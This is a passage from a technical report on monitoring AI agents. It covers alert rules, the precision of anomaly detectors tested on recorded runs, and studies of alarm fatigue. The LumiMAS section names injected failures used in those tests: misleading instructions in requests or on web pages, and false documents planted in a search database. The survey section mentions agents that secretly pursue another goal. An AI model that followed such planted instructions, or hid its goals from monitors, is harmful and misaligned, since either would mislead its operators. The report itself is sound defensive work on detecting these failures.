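| Agent refunds wrong amounts, logged as "ok" | never fires | never fires | never fires |

After the failure rate jumps from 2% to 6%, the agent fails 60 runs a day instead of 20. The day-on-day difference is 4 percentage points, so the rate-of-change alert fires. On day 2 the difference is 6 − 6 = 0 and the alert clears, although nobody has fixed anything. If the alerting software closes cleared alerts automatically, the recipient may conclude that the problem went away. A rate-of-change alert should therefore stay open until a person closes it.

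CUSUM has the opposite problem. It adds 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 points a day, so after five days S is 18.75. Once someone repairs the fault, S falls by only 0.25 a day, and the alert would continue for more than two months, so someone has to reset the sum by hand. The textbook chapter describes a refinement by Lucas and Crosier, who restart the sum at H/2 instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average time to find a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.35, but shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 samples to 430.

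In the slow rise, the first two days add nothing to the sum, S, because 0.1 and 0.2 are below the allowance. From day 3, S is 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80, 1.25, 1.80 and 2.45, passing the limit on day 9, when the error rate is 2.9%. The fault has spoiled 45 additional runs by then, and 3,240 by day 80, when the threshold alert fires.

Chance variation would change these dates. The threshold alert would probably fire around day 70, on a day that happened to be worse than the days around it. The day-on-day alert would probably also fire within about six weeks, because the scatter grows with the error rate. But a random bad day would trigger it, it would clear the next morning, and the recipient would see no sign of a trend.

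A rate-of-change alert will miss an agent that has failed 15% of its runs since launch, because the failure rate hasn't changed. CUSUM will detect the problem quickly if μ, the expected failure rate, is set to a target of 2%. But if the team estimated μ from the agent's first weeks, μ is 15%, so the sum stays near zero and CUSUM doesn't trigger an alert.

No rule in the table catches the wrong refunds, because all three calculate from `outcome`, which was "completed" for the kettle run. More sensitive limits would only add false alarms. The shop would need new fields, such as the amount refunded and the price of the item the customer complained about. A program could then count mismatches, and a threshold of one might be enough.

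### Error budgets and burn rate

Large web services often base their alerts on a service level objective, a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the number of failures that the team has agreed to accept. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using it up:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − objective)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 10, it lasts three. Google recommends paging someone when a service uses 2% of the budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. The multipliers follow from

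burn rate = share of budget × 30 days / window

which gives 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4 for the hour, 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6 for the six hours, and 0.10 × 720 / 72 = 1 for the three days. Google's full configuration adds a ticket at a burn rate of 3 over 24 hours.

Suppose the shop sets an objective of 97%, allowing 900 failed runs out of 30,000 a month. The rules then amount to these limits:

| Window | Burn rate | Error rate at which the rule fires | Action |
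|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 43.2% | page |
| 6 hours | 6 | 18% | page |
| 24 hours | 3 | 9% | ticket |
| 3 days | 1 | 3% | ticket |

Despite its name, a burn-rate alert is a threshold alert. It fires when the budget is used up faster than a set limit, and that speed is the error rate divided by a constant. If the agent's error rate rose twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%, the burn rate would reach only 0.67 and no rule would fire. If the error rate had been 15% since launch, the burn rate would stay at 5 and both tickets would open, even though nothing had changed.

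The long windows make burn-rate rules better than a single 10% threshold at catching small faults. After the jump to 6%, the three-day average passes 3% within 18 hours and opens a ticket, which stays open as long as the fault lasts. In the slow rise, the ticket opens on about day 12, three days after the CUSUM alert.

Several windows are necessary because a rule with only one misses burn rates just below its limit. Google calculates that a one-hour rule with a limit of 36 would never fire at a steady burn rate of 35, although the service would use up its monthly error budget in 20.5 hours. Google also pairs each window with another a twelfth as long and requires both to exceed the limit. Without the short window, a one-hour alert could keep firing for almost an hour after a repair. However, the refund agent has only three or four runs in a five-minute window, so one or two failures decide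 whether that window exceeds the limit.

Two other details matter for agents, which often have fewer users and lower success rates than websites. With an objective of 90%, a complete outage has a burn rate of only 10, so a rule at 14.4 can never fire. The same is true of any objective below about 93%. Low traffic causes the reverse problem. At ten requests an hour and an objective of 99.9%, one failed request uses 13.9% of the month's budget and pages someone immediately. (Google gives the burn rate in this example as 1,000, but 10% divided by 0.1% is 100, and only 100 fits the 13.9%.)

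### Missing events and heartbeats

When an agent stops completely, it logs no errors, and its error rate becomes zero divided by zero. A missing-event alert counts finished runs instead:

```
finished = count(run_id where outcome != "" and time in last 15 min)
if finished = 0: page
```

The program has to treat an empty result as zero. In some monitoring systems, a query that matches no entries returns no value, so an alert that compares the result with a threshold never fires.

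The length of the window depends on how often a healthy agent would leave it empty. If runs finish independently at a steady average rate, and λ is the number expected in the window, the chance of finding none is

P(0) = e^(−λ)

At a constant 1,000 runs a day, an average of λ = 1,000 / 96 ≈ 10.4 runs finish in each 15-minute window. The chance that none finish in a given window is e^(−10.4), or about 1 in 33,000. A year has 35,040 such windows, so the shop would get about one false alarm a year.

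This holds if the program checks fixed windows, such as 10:00 to 10:15. If it continuously measures the time since the last finished run, it will also catch 15-minute gaps that straddle two windows. A year has 365,000 gaps between runs, each with the same 1-in-33,000 chance of lasting longer than 15 minutes, so there would be about 11 false alarms a year. Waiting about 18.5 minutes before alerting would bring the number back to one.

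Low traffic at night causes far more false alarms. Suppose the shop still handles 1,000 runs a day, but only eight an hour between midnight and six. A 15-minute window during those hours averages two runs, and the chance of an empty one is e^(−2), or 13.5%. With 24 such windows a night, the alert would wake someone about three times a night, or nearly 1,200 times a year. A one-hour window would average eight runs and cause less than one false alarm a year, but a real stop could go unnoticed for an hour or more.

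The rule also works poorly for partial failures. If the agent finishes only half its usual runs during the day, it still averages 5.2 runs per 15-minute window, and the first empty window takes about 45 hours on average to appear. Detecting this kind of failure requires comparing the number of finished runs with the same hour a week earlier.

For jobs that run on a schedule, the team knows when to expect the event and needs no probabilities. Prometheus calls the time of the last success the key measurement for such a job. In its guidance on alerts, Prometheus recommends allowing enough time for at least two full runs before paging anyone, so a job that starts every four hours and takes an hour would get ten hours. Robust Perception's *idempotent cron jobs are operable cron jobs* is stricter. For a daily job, it allows one day plus the longest likely running time:

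```
if now - last_success > 26 h: alert
```

This rule fires after a single failed night. A looser rule that waits for two nightly cycles, allowing two hours for each run, would fire after 52 hours. For a shop's nightly program that compares refunds with orders, the looser rule would avoid an alert each time a single run fails by chance, but would leave refunds unchecked for an additional day.

A heartbeat is a signal that a system sends regularly to show that it is working. It is useful only if the system sends it after completing some work. Many teams instead check whether the agent's process is running, by sending it a simple request. The process can answer that request even while its main loop waits forever for a reply from the model, or while every refund fails. This check would have passed throughout the 13 hours in which Wu's assistant sent empty replies. A heartbeat sent after each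 reply would also have missed the failure, unless the program first checked that the reply contained text.

The form that Prometheus recommends is a dummy item that passes through every stage of the system and carries the time at which it started. Each stage reports the latest one it has received, which shows both whether work is getting through and where it stops. Prometheus adds that a system without quiet periods may not need one, because real work serves the purpose. The refund agent does have quiet periods, so the shop could send the test order with the kettle and the coffee machine through the agent every ten minutes at night:

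```
if now - last_correct_test_refund > 25 min: page
```

The 25 minutes allow for one failed test. Since the time updates only when the refund is exactly $35, the rule detects a complete stop, a stuck loop and some wrong amounts. The program that checks the rule has to run outside the agent's server, or one crash will stop both.

### The dispute over learned baselines

To catch slow drift, AWS advises against relying only on static thresholds, which it lists among the common mistakes in monitoring agents. It also advises against a baseline fixed at deployment, because normal behaviour changes and every day will eventually look abnormal. It recommends a rolling baseline instead, with a window of a week for agents that the team is still changing and a month or longer for stable ones.

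In the first edition of its book, Google rejected learned thresholds for alerts, apart from simple rules that detect sudden changes in user traffic. It accepted more fragile methods for uses such as capacity planning, where a mistake doesn't page anyone.

Google's practice has since moved closer to AWS's advice. In *AI in SRE*, a post on Google's use of AI in operations, Malesevic and Heiser explain that the company's cloud products serve such varied workloads that one static threshold rarely suits them all. Google now adds alerts based on learned patterns, using models such as TimesFM, which forecasts series of measurements. Malesevic and Heiser are more cautious in a longer white paper, also titled *AI in SRE*, which they wrote with Papapanagiotou and another colleague. There they report that finding anomalies in ordinary monitoring data has "proven challenging", because a product launch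 or a normal shift in traffic can look like a failure. They describe a system that looks for outages in customers' complaints instead. Neither text gives a false-alarm rate, so Google's change in practice doesn't show which method works better.

Arithmetic shows that a rolling baseline misses slow drift, which settles part of the dispute. When the error rate rises by 0.1 points a day, the mean of the previous 28 days rises too, about two weeks behind. The drift also raises the standard deviation. Ignoring chance variation, the current value never gets more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so an alert set at 3 never fires, even when the error rate reaches 20%. With the one-week window that AWS suggests for agents that are being actively changed, the distance stays below one. The rolling baseline therefore misses the failure that AWS wants it to catch, unless the drift is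 fast compared with the window.

CUSUM catches this drift because μ stays fixed at 2%. If μ followed a short rolling mean, CUSUM would miss the drift too. AWS is right that a reference can't stay fixed forever, so the team changes μ, but only after someone has read a sample of recent runs and decided that the new level is acceptable. The team uses the rolling baseline only for sudden changes.

A rolling baseline also becomes less sensitive after a jump. Two weeks after the error rate went from 2% to 6%, the 28-day window contains 14 days at each level. The mean is 4% and the standard deviation is about 2 points, so the limit is about 10%. The learned limit is then no stricter than the fixed threshold for detecting the next fault.

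### Model updates and small samples

A new model or prompt can change every measurement without causing a failure. Suppose the shop switches to a model that writes longer replies, and the average cost of a run rises from 6.7 to 10 cents. A threshold alert at 9 cents fires every day until someone raises the threshold. A day-on-day alert fires once, and CUSUM keeps firing until someone sets a new μ. An alert on a rolling baseline fires for a few days and stops once the baseline adapts, which would also happen if the extra cost came from a loop. AWS recommends comparing anomalies with the dates of configuration and model changes, so the log must record the model's version.

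Setting a new μ too early can cause false alerts. An estimate from a single day of 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.44 points, larger than the allowance of 0.25. If that day happened to be 0.44 points better than average, S would grow by 0.19 a day and the alert would fire after 11 days. With two weeks of data, the standard error falls to 0.12 points, which is below the allowance. AWS recommends two to four weeks of baseline data, which fits this calculation. Until the team has that much data, it has to rely on fixed thresholds and heartbeats, which need no history. Yanco and Koss also warn that rules based on history can be unreliable for new workloads, and suggest applying them only to totals across workloads until enough data exists.

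Small samples affect all rules on percentages. During a night hour with eight runs, a single error is a rate of 12.5%, above the 10% threshold. The chance of at least one error among eight runs is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%, so an hourly version of the threshold alert would fire on most nights. The pseudocode can require a minimum number of runs, such as 200, before it calculates a rate at all:

```
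if runs >= 200 and x >= 10: alert
```

For an agent that handles 20 runs a day, a result would then take ten days. Having someone check every failed run, or counting failures over a month, makes more sense for such an agent.

For low traffic, Google also suggests generating artificial requests, combining several small services into one measurement, or accepting a lower objective. Each can hide failures. If artificial requests succeed while real ones fail, the successes lower the error rate, so the shop should calculate the rate for its test orders separately. Combining the refund agent with a busier agent that answers delivery questions would give steadier percentages, but every refund could then fail without changing the combined error rate much.

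### Which agent signals suit which rule

The signals that CNCF recommends for agents fit different calculations:

| Signal | Suitable rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a single run | hard limit, then a multiple of the usual cost | a gradual rise across all runs |
| Average cost per run | CUSUM with a fixed μ | a few very expensive runs |
| Identical tool calls in a row | threshold on the count | a loop that varies its requests |
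| Age of the oldest request for approval | missing-event alert with a deadline | approvals given without reading |
| Finished runs | missing-event alert by hour, plus a heartbeat | wrong results in finished runs |

For cost, hard limits on steps and on calls to each tool have to come first because, as CNCF points out, an agent working on several things at once can exhaust a budget within seconds. Alerts are for slower problems, such as a text that grows with every step. One runaway run can distort the rolling average that CNCF uses as a yardstick. If one of the shop's 1,000 daily runs costs $67, it doubles the day's mean cost per run, and with it any limit defined as a multiple of the mean. The median, the cost of the middle run when the team sorts them by cost, barely moves:

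```
usual = median(run_cost over previous 7 days)
if run_cost > 5 * usual: alert
```

A simple threshold works for repeated tool calls because a healthy agent rarely makes the same call three times in a row with the same inputs. But the shop's log records only the name of the tool, so three calls to `find_orders` could be a loop or separate lookups for a customer with three orders. The rule also needs each call's inputs, or at least a short code calculated from them. A program can compare these codes without storing personal data.

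Requests for a person's approval each have their own starting time, so the rule can give each one a deadline:

```
oldest = min(requested_at where approval = "waiting")
if staffed_hours(oldest, now) > 2: alert
```

Counting only the hours when someone is on duty prevents an alert at 1 a.m. for a request that arrived at 11 p.m. A day with no requests needs a rule too. If the agent averages 12 approval requests a day, the chance of a day without any is e^(−12), about 1 in 160,000. A day without requests almost certainly means that the agent has stopped running or is issuing large refunds without asking for approval.

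## Tests of anomaly detectors on recorded agent runs

Most alert rules use one quantity, such as the daily error rate. An anomaly detector combines many measurements of a single run, so it might flag a run in which each value is acceptable but the combination is odd. Researchers test detectors on recorded runs labeled normal or anomalous. Reported accuracies reach 98%, but a team that wants to send alerts from a detector also needs to know what the researchers counted as an anomaly and how often the detector flags a normal run.

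### Two agent systems and 16 measurements

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tests eight detectors on runs from two systems. One is a stock market assistant with three agents and nine tools for looking up share prices, company transactions and similar facts. The other is a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. To get varied behaviour from the stock assistant, the researchers gave it 525 user requests and combined three language models with three sets of standing instructions, one of them deliberately vague.

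They recorded the runs with OpenTelemetry and reduced each trace to 16 features covering tokens, time, the path of the run (how many steps, tools and agents), the prompts and the model. For the refund shop's kettle run, the features would include seven steps, three tool calls, 11 seconds and 6,700 tokens.

To label the runs, annotators wrote down the path they expected for each request. A script then marked a run as anomalous if it left that path ("drift"), called any agent or tool more than once (a "cycle"), or contained a logged error.

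Pathak and colleagues report 4,275 runs for the stock assistant, but their counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger total is almost certainly right, because it equals 525 × 3 × 3 and the reported results fit a test set of 709 runs, which is 15% of 4,725. The research assistant produced 894 runs, 321 normal and 573 anomalous.

Two of the eight detectors stand for different ways of learning. XGBoost is a supervised method: it builds a series of decision trees from runs of both kinds, with their labels. SVDD (support vector data description) is a one-class method. It learns from normal runs only, draws a boundary around them and flags whatever falls outside. A team can usually collect normal runs more easily than labelled failures, so the one-class method is the more practical of the two. The researchers used 70% of the runs for training and 15% for tuning,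 and tested on the rest:

| System | Detector | Accuracy | Anomalies missed | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock assistant | XGBoost | 98.0% | 13 of 438 | 1 of 271 |
| Stock assistant | SVDD | 96.5% | 16 of 438 | 9 of 271 |
| Research assistant | XGBoost | 94.8% | 1 of 86 | 6 of 49 |
| Research assistant | SVDD | 89.6% | 2 of 86 | 12 of 49 |

The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. K-means, a clustering method that trains without labels, was 85% accurate on the stock assistant, but by the same calculation it flagged 84 of the 271 normal runs.

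Each of the 525 requests appears nine times in the stock data. Pathak and colleagues don't mention keeping runs of the same request together when they split the data, so the test set probably repeats many requests from the training set. Detecting anomalies would be harder for an agent that receives new requests every day.

### How much of the 98% is the labelling rule

The rule for cycles is so strict that a run would count as anomalous if the agent made separate lookups for a customer with two orders, or if a tool worked on the second attempt. By this rule, about half of the stock assistant's anomalous runs (1,484 of 2,921) contained a cycle.

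The researchers estimated that the counts of tools, agents, steps and distinct steps had the most influence on XGBoost and SVDD. A run with more steps than distinct steps has repeated something, which may be why the script labelled it anomalous. The detectors may therefore have partly relearned the labelling rule, in which case a simple count of repeated calls would catch many of the same runs. Of the anomalous runs, 1,245 contained a logged error, including some that also had repetition. A check of the `status` field would find these errors without any training.

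SVDD also missed all 13 anomalies that XGBoost missed. The hard cases were short runs that left the expected path without repeating a call or logging an error, so their measurements looked ordinary. Pathak and colleagues describe them as strong examples of silent failures. There were few of them, but a team would want a detector mainly for such runs, since simpler rules can find the other anomalies.

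The labels also leave out some of the silent failures that the paper sets out to address, including answers that omit something the user asked for, tools that return wrong results without an error, and context that fails to reach the next agent. A run with one of these faults counted as normal unless it also left the expected path, repeated a call or logged an error. The kettle run called three tools once each, in the expected order and without an error, so it would have been labelled normal, and flagging it would have lowered a detector's accuracy.

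Pathak and colleagues suggest that the remaining mistakes come from ambiguous runs. They argue that the detectors' accuracy exceeds the agreement between the two annotators, which they give as 97.6% for the stock assistant and 80.6% for the research assistant. But SVDD's accuracy of 96.5% is below 97.6%, and the agreement figures can't be compared directly with accuracy because they are values of Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators marked similar shares of runs as anomalous, they agreed on roughly 99% and 91% of runs. SVDD's accuracy is below both figures, and XGBoost's exceeds only the second.

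### Precision when failures are rare

In the stock assistant's data, 62% of the runs were anomalous. Few companies would keep an agent that failed so often. Because precision depends heavily on how common failures are, a detector's precision on this data may not hold for agents in regular use.

Suppose an agent completes N runs and a share π of them fail. A detector with recall r flags rπN of the failures. It also flags a share f of the normal runs, called its false-positive rate, which adds f(1 − π)N false alarms. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts, N cancels out:

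precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For SVDD on the stock assistant, r is 422/438, or 96.3%, and f is 9/271, or 3.3%. If only 1% of runs failed, its precision would be

0.963 × 0.01 / (0.963 × 0.01 + 0.033 × 0.99) ≈ 23%

The table repeats this calculation for the other detectors and other failure shares. All rows except the first are calculated from the test counts, assuming that r and f would stay the same in everyday use.

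| Share of runs that fail | Stock, XGBoost | Stock, SVDD | Research, XGBoost | Research, SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62–64%, as in the tests | 99.8% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 97% | 76% | 47% | 31% |
| 1% | 73% | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

If 10 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily runs failed and SVDD did as well as it did on the stock assistant, it would flag nearly all of the 10, along with 33 normal runs. At $60 of staff time per false alarm, those 33 would cost the shop almost $2,000 a day. At its false-positive rate on the research assistant, SVDD would raise about 240 false alarms a day.

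XGBoost's estimated precision of 73% is much higher, but it depends on a single false positive in 271. The 95% confidence interval for that false positive rate is about 0.01% to 2%, so the precision could be from 32% to 99%. SVDD's nine false positives give a narrower range of about 14% to 39%.

Most tests are too small to show whether a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for automatic alerts. Ewaschuk calls an alert broken if it is right less than half the time. To meet that standard, a detector's false-positive rate can't be larger than about rπ, where r is the share of failures it catches and π is the share of runs that fail. If 1% of runs fail, the limit is about 1%, even for a detector that catches every failure. If a detector raises no false alarms in n normal runs, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. A test would therefore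 need at least 300 normal runs without a false alarm, or 3,000 if one run in a thousand fails.

A detector with a precision of 23% shouldn't page anyone about single runs, but it can help choose which runs to review. If 1% of runs failed, the shop's reviewer, who reads 20 runs each morning, would find one failure every five days on average in a random sample. Picking the 20 from the flagged runs would give four or five failures a day, though only of the kinds that the detector flags.

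The shop could also count flagged runs and alert on the daily total. An ordinary day would produce about 43, with a standard deviation of around 6. If a new fault spoiled 30 more runs and the detector could recognise it, the total would rise by about 28, more than four standard deviations. The total can therefore reveal such a fault even though most flagged runs are normal.

### When normal behaviour changes

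A one-class detector's accuracy depends on how well it represents normal runs. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that representation becomes outdated. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a log and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal runs, it reconstructs similar runs well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. One version uses measurements such as duration, token counts and tool failures. Another uses numerical summaries of the text the models wrote, and a third combines the two.

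The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs for each of seven applications, including a trip planner and a program that writes Instagram posts. They deliberately caused failures using misleading instructions in a user's request or on a web page, false documents in the database that an agent searched, and questions chosen to provoke invented or biased answers. Each test set had 100 normal and 100 failed runs.

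In the main tests, the combined detector caught 77% of the failures on average and flagged 27% of the normal runs. At a failure share of 1%, its precision would be less than 3%. The average conceals large differences between failures:

| Failure | Failed runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page keeps the agent following links | 94% | 6% |
| Misleading instructions in the request | 84% | 24% |
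| Invented answers | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False documents in the database | 61% | 65% |

The malicious web page makes the agent loop, which lengthens runs and changes the order of events. A false document changes what the agent writes but may not change the number of steps. For false documents, the combined detector flagged normal runs more often than failed ones. The text-only version did better because the evidence was in the text, flagging 71% of failed runs and 28% of normal ones.

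A team could reduce the false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, although it would then miss more failures. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall on a validation set in which half the runs were failures. When failures are rare, the best threshold is stricter, so a team could probably achieve more than 3% with careful tuning. Training used only normal runs, but the researchers still needed 100 failed runs per test to set the threshold.

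They then changed the trip planner without retraining the detector. Rewording one agent's description raised the false-positive rate only from 25% to 27%, but adding a tool that checks the weather raised it to 89%. If giving the refund shop's agent a new tool caused the same jump, daily false alarms would immediately rise from about 250 to 880.

Retraining takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting new normal runs takes longer, and someone has to check that they are normal. A team can therefore expect to be without the detector for a while after each change to the tools.

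Changes in what customers ask for could have a similar effect. After a holiday sale, the refund agent would handle more requests involving gifts, orders with several items and customers without an order number. None of the detector tests described here covered weeks of such changes in an agent's traffic, so their false-positive rates apply to traffic like the training data.

### Checking whether the tool calls fit together

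A detector could find the mistake in the kettle refund by comparing the inputs of different calls, but not by counting steps and tokens. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector that makes this kind of comparison.

TraceAegis collects tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It uses normal runs to work out which tools usually come before which, and divides each run into short sequences. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For a clinic's triage agent, for example, several runs might produce the rule that knee or arm pain goes with a referral to orthopaedics. When a new run arrives, the detector first checks whether its sequences have occurred before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. A run in which the agent refers a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first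 check and fail the second.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the triage agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs contained sequences that never occur in normal runs, and the other half contained familiar sequences with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal triage runs and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchase runs. The reported figures fit a test with 300 normal runs per agent, in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 triage runs (3%) and 21 purchase runs (7%). If 1% of runs were abnormal, about 23% of the flagged triage runs and 12% of the flagged purchase runs would be abnormal.

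These results depend on the model that writes and checks the rules. Calculated the same way, the false-positive rate ranged from 1% to 36% across five models and the two agents. Without the step that divides runs into short sequences, accuracy on the triage agent fell from 96.5% to 70.8%, because single rules mixed up visits to several departments.

The method suits the refund shop if the gateway records both the item in the complaint and the item refunded. The team would also have to train the detector on correct refunds, or it would treat overpayment as normal. Any unfamiliar sequence counts as an anomaly, so a legitimate new way of handling refunds would set off alerts until the team added examples of it.

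Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws in software. Testers planted 140 anomalies in the order or content of the agent's steps, and TraceAegis caught 132. Of the four detector tests, this one is the closest to everyday use, but the testers chose the anomalies and ran the attacks in a controlled environment. The researchers don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis flagged, so its precision is unknown.

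### Planted mistakes and unforeseen ones

All of these tests need many examples of failure, but recorded failures with reliable labels are scarce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore created their own for *TrajAD*. They took successful runs from an existing collection, changed one step in each, and had a language model continue the run from that step. Because they knew which step they had changed, they knew where each failure began.

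The resulting set contained 63,484 runs, half of them normal, from mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. The planted anomalies fall into three groups of similar size. In the first, the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong call and fails the task. In the second, it completes the task with needless steps. In the third, it carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. Human reviewers checked 500 runs and agreed with the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

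TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained to read a run and report whether it was anomalous and where the mistake was. It reached a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. It identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the mistake in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without the training. When an alert identifies the right step, the person who receives it has less of the trace to read.

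TrajAD reports no false-positive rate. If its precision and recall both refer to anomalous runs, the balanced test set implies a false-positive rate of about 17%. At that rate, if one run in a hundred fails, about 5% of the runs flagged would be real failures. The detector may also have learned to recognise how the anomalous runs were made, because a different model wrote everything after the altered step and its style may differ from that of the original model.

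Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD without any household tasks and then tested it on them. Its combined score for precision and recall (macro-F1) was 83.1%, almost equal to the 83.8% of a version that had seen such tasks. It was less accurate at finding the step where the mistake occurred, at 38% against 53%. The detector could therefore recognise known kinds of mistake in a new setting. But all the mistakes came from the same three groups as in training, so the experiment gives no evidence about kinds of mistake that nobody foresaw.

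A one-class detector has an advantage in principle because it can flag a kind of failure without having seen examples of it. But researchers can measure its recall only on failures they thought to include. A recall of 96% on known kinds of anomaly is therefore weak evidence of how many of the unforeseen incidents in Wu's assistant a detector would have caught.

### What the researchers called an anomaly

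The tests are hard to compare because they measure different things. The false-positive rates and precision figures below were calculated for this report, except for the false-positive rate that LumiMAS reports.

| Detector | What counts as an anomaly | Normal runs flagged | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVDD, from Pathak and colleagues, stock assistant | unexpected path, repeated call or logged error | 3% | 23% |
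| SVDD, research assistant | the same | 24% | 4% |
| LumiMAS, combined | attacks, invented answers, biased answers | 27% | 3% |
| TraceAegis, triage agent | unfamiliar sequence of calls, or content that doesn't fit | 3% | 23% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | the same | 7% | 12% |
| TrajAD | planted mistakes, needless steps, failure to stop | about 17%, if precision refers to anomalies | 5% |

The figures can't be used to rank the detectors because their tasks differed. An unexpected tool call is easier to find than a biased answer, and TrajAD covered five kinds of work while TraceAegis learned one agent at a time. Every precision in the last column is below 50%, even for detectors with accuracies above 90%.

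The definitions also classify particular runs differently. If the refund agent looks up the same order twice and then refunds the right amount, the run is an anomaly under Pathak and colleagues' rule, and TrajAD would class it as inefficient, though the shop would hardly care. The kettle refund is normal under Pathak and colleagues' rule, a task failure under TrajAD's definition, and an anomaly under TraceAegis if the rule about matching items exists. A team that adopts a detector should therefore first label a sample of its own runs by its own definition of failure, then measure the detector's false-positive rate on that sample.

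Wang and colleagues also point out in their survey that the same run can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another, so any verdict based on logs means little without the criteria behind it. They class nine of their 90 studies as anomaly detection, including those of Pathak and colleagues and of Solomon and colleagues but not TraceAegis or TrajAD. Five cover only safety risks, such as an agent that secretly pursues another goal, two cover only failures in execution, and two cover both. So an honest agent that gets an ordinary task wrong, the most common worry at the refund shop, has received less attention than a dangerous one.

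The survey also separates detectors by the evidence they use. Some use signals such as counts, times and sequences. Others have a language model read the run with its task in mind, which can reveal failures that no count reflects, but the model's reliability is open to question, as with any reader of logs. One detector combines the two approaches to detect cycles. It looks for repeated calls and then checks whether their content is also similar, which is a better rule for an alert than treating every repeated call as an anomaly.

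Only four of the nine can give a result during a run. The others, including Pathak and colleagues' detectors, need the complete record. This makes little difference for a refund agent whose runs last 11 seconds, because a person receiving the alert couldn't intervene in that time anyway. For an agent that works for hours, a detector that needs the complete record may report a failure too late for anyone to limit it.

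None of the four detector tests measured what happened after an alert. They counted a failure as caught when the program flagged the run. At the shop, someone would have to open the traces for about 43 alerts on an ordinary day and recognise the 10 real failures among them. If that person dismissed half of the real failures as false alarms, the shop would catch 48% of its failures, even though the detector flagged 96%.

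## Studies of people who receive alerts: false alarms, fatigue and trust in silence

Google's advice against noisy alerts rests on the assumption that people respond better when they receive fewer alerts. Researchers have examined parts of that assumption with students in laboratories and with nurses, doctors and air traffic controllers at work.

### Response rates in the laboratory

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered all or none.

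Matching is a poor strategy when nobody can check an alarm and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random quarter is right only 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. More generally, let p be the precision, B the harm that answering a real alert prevents, and C the cost of answering a false one. Answering is worthwhile when

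p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the limit is 50%. For the refund shop's duplicate-refund alert, B is $16,600 / 4 = $4,150 and C is $60, so the limit is about 1.4%. The alert's precision of 7% is well above that, so the shop should want every alert answered. But the clerk on call loses sleep answering them and doesn't get the $4,150 that the shop saves.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm marked as faulty. They couldn't check whether the alarm was right, and they lost as many points for a wrong decision as they earned for a right one. By the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms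 when 10% were true, and to nearly all when 70% or 90% were true.

Most of the students weren't matching, even though these averages look like matching. Of the 56, 35 either answered or ignored at least 90% of their alarms. The students had practised on 100 containers with feedback and knew the alarm's exact reliability, which may be why more of them responded this way than in the test by Bliss and colleagues. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored nearly every alarm, and three answered every one. If people differ as much on a real on-call rota, the response to an alert depends on who is on call.

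If the shop's clerks answered only 16% of the duplicate-refund alerts, the alert's yearly profit would fall from $13,480 to about $2,160, which would be a strong argument for a stricter rule. But a clerk can usually check an alert by comparing the refund with the order, and being able to check changes the result.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check each alarm against an image of the container. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, nobody ignored 90% of them. Most students checked nearly every alarm, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were right. When 90% of alarms were true, many students responded without checking, and only 87% of decisions were right. Students made better decisions with the less precise alarm but had less time to order supplies. In the three groups with the lowest precision,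 they placed about 19% fewer orders than the students who couldn't check.

Lengthening the check to 14 seconds made little difference, as only three of 60 students then ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the last experiment, Manzey and colleagues added another task, and the extra workload changed how students responded. A clerk with other urgent work may therefore respond differently from one who has time to check.

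### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

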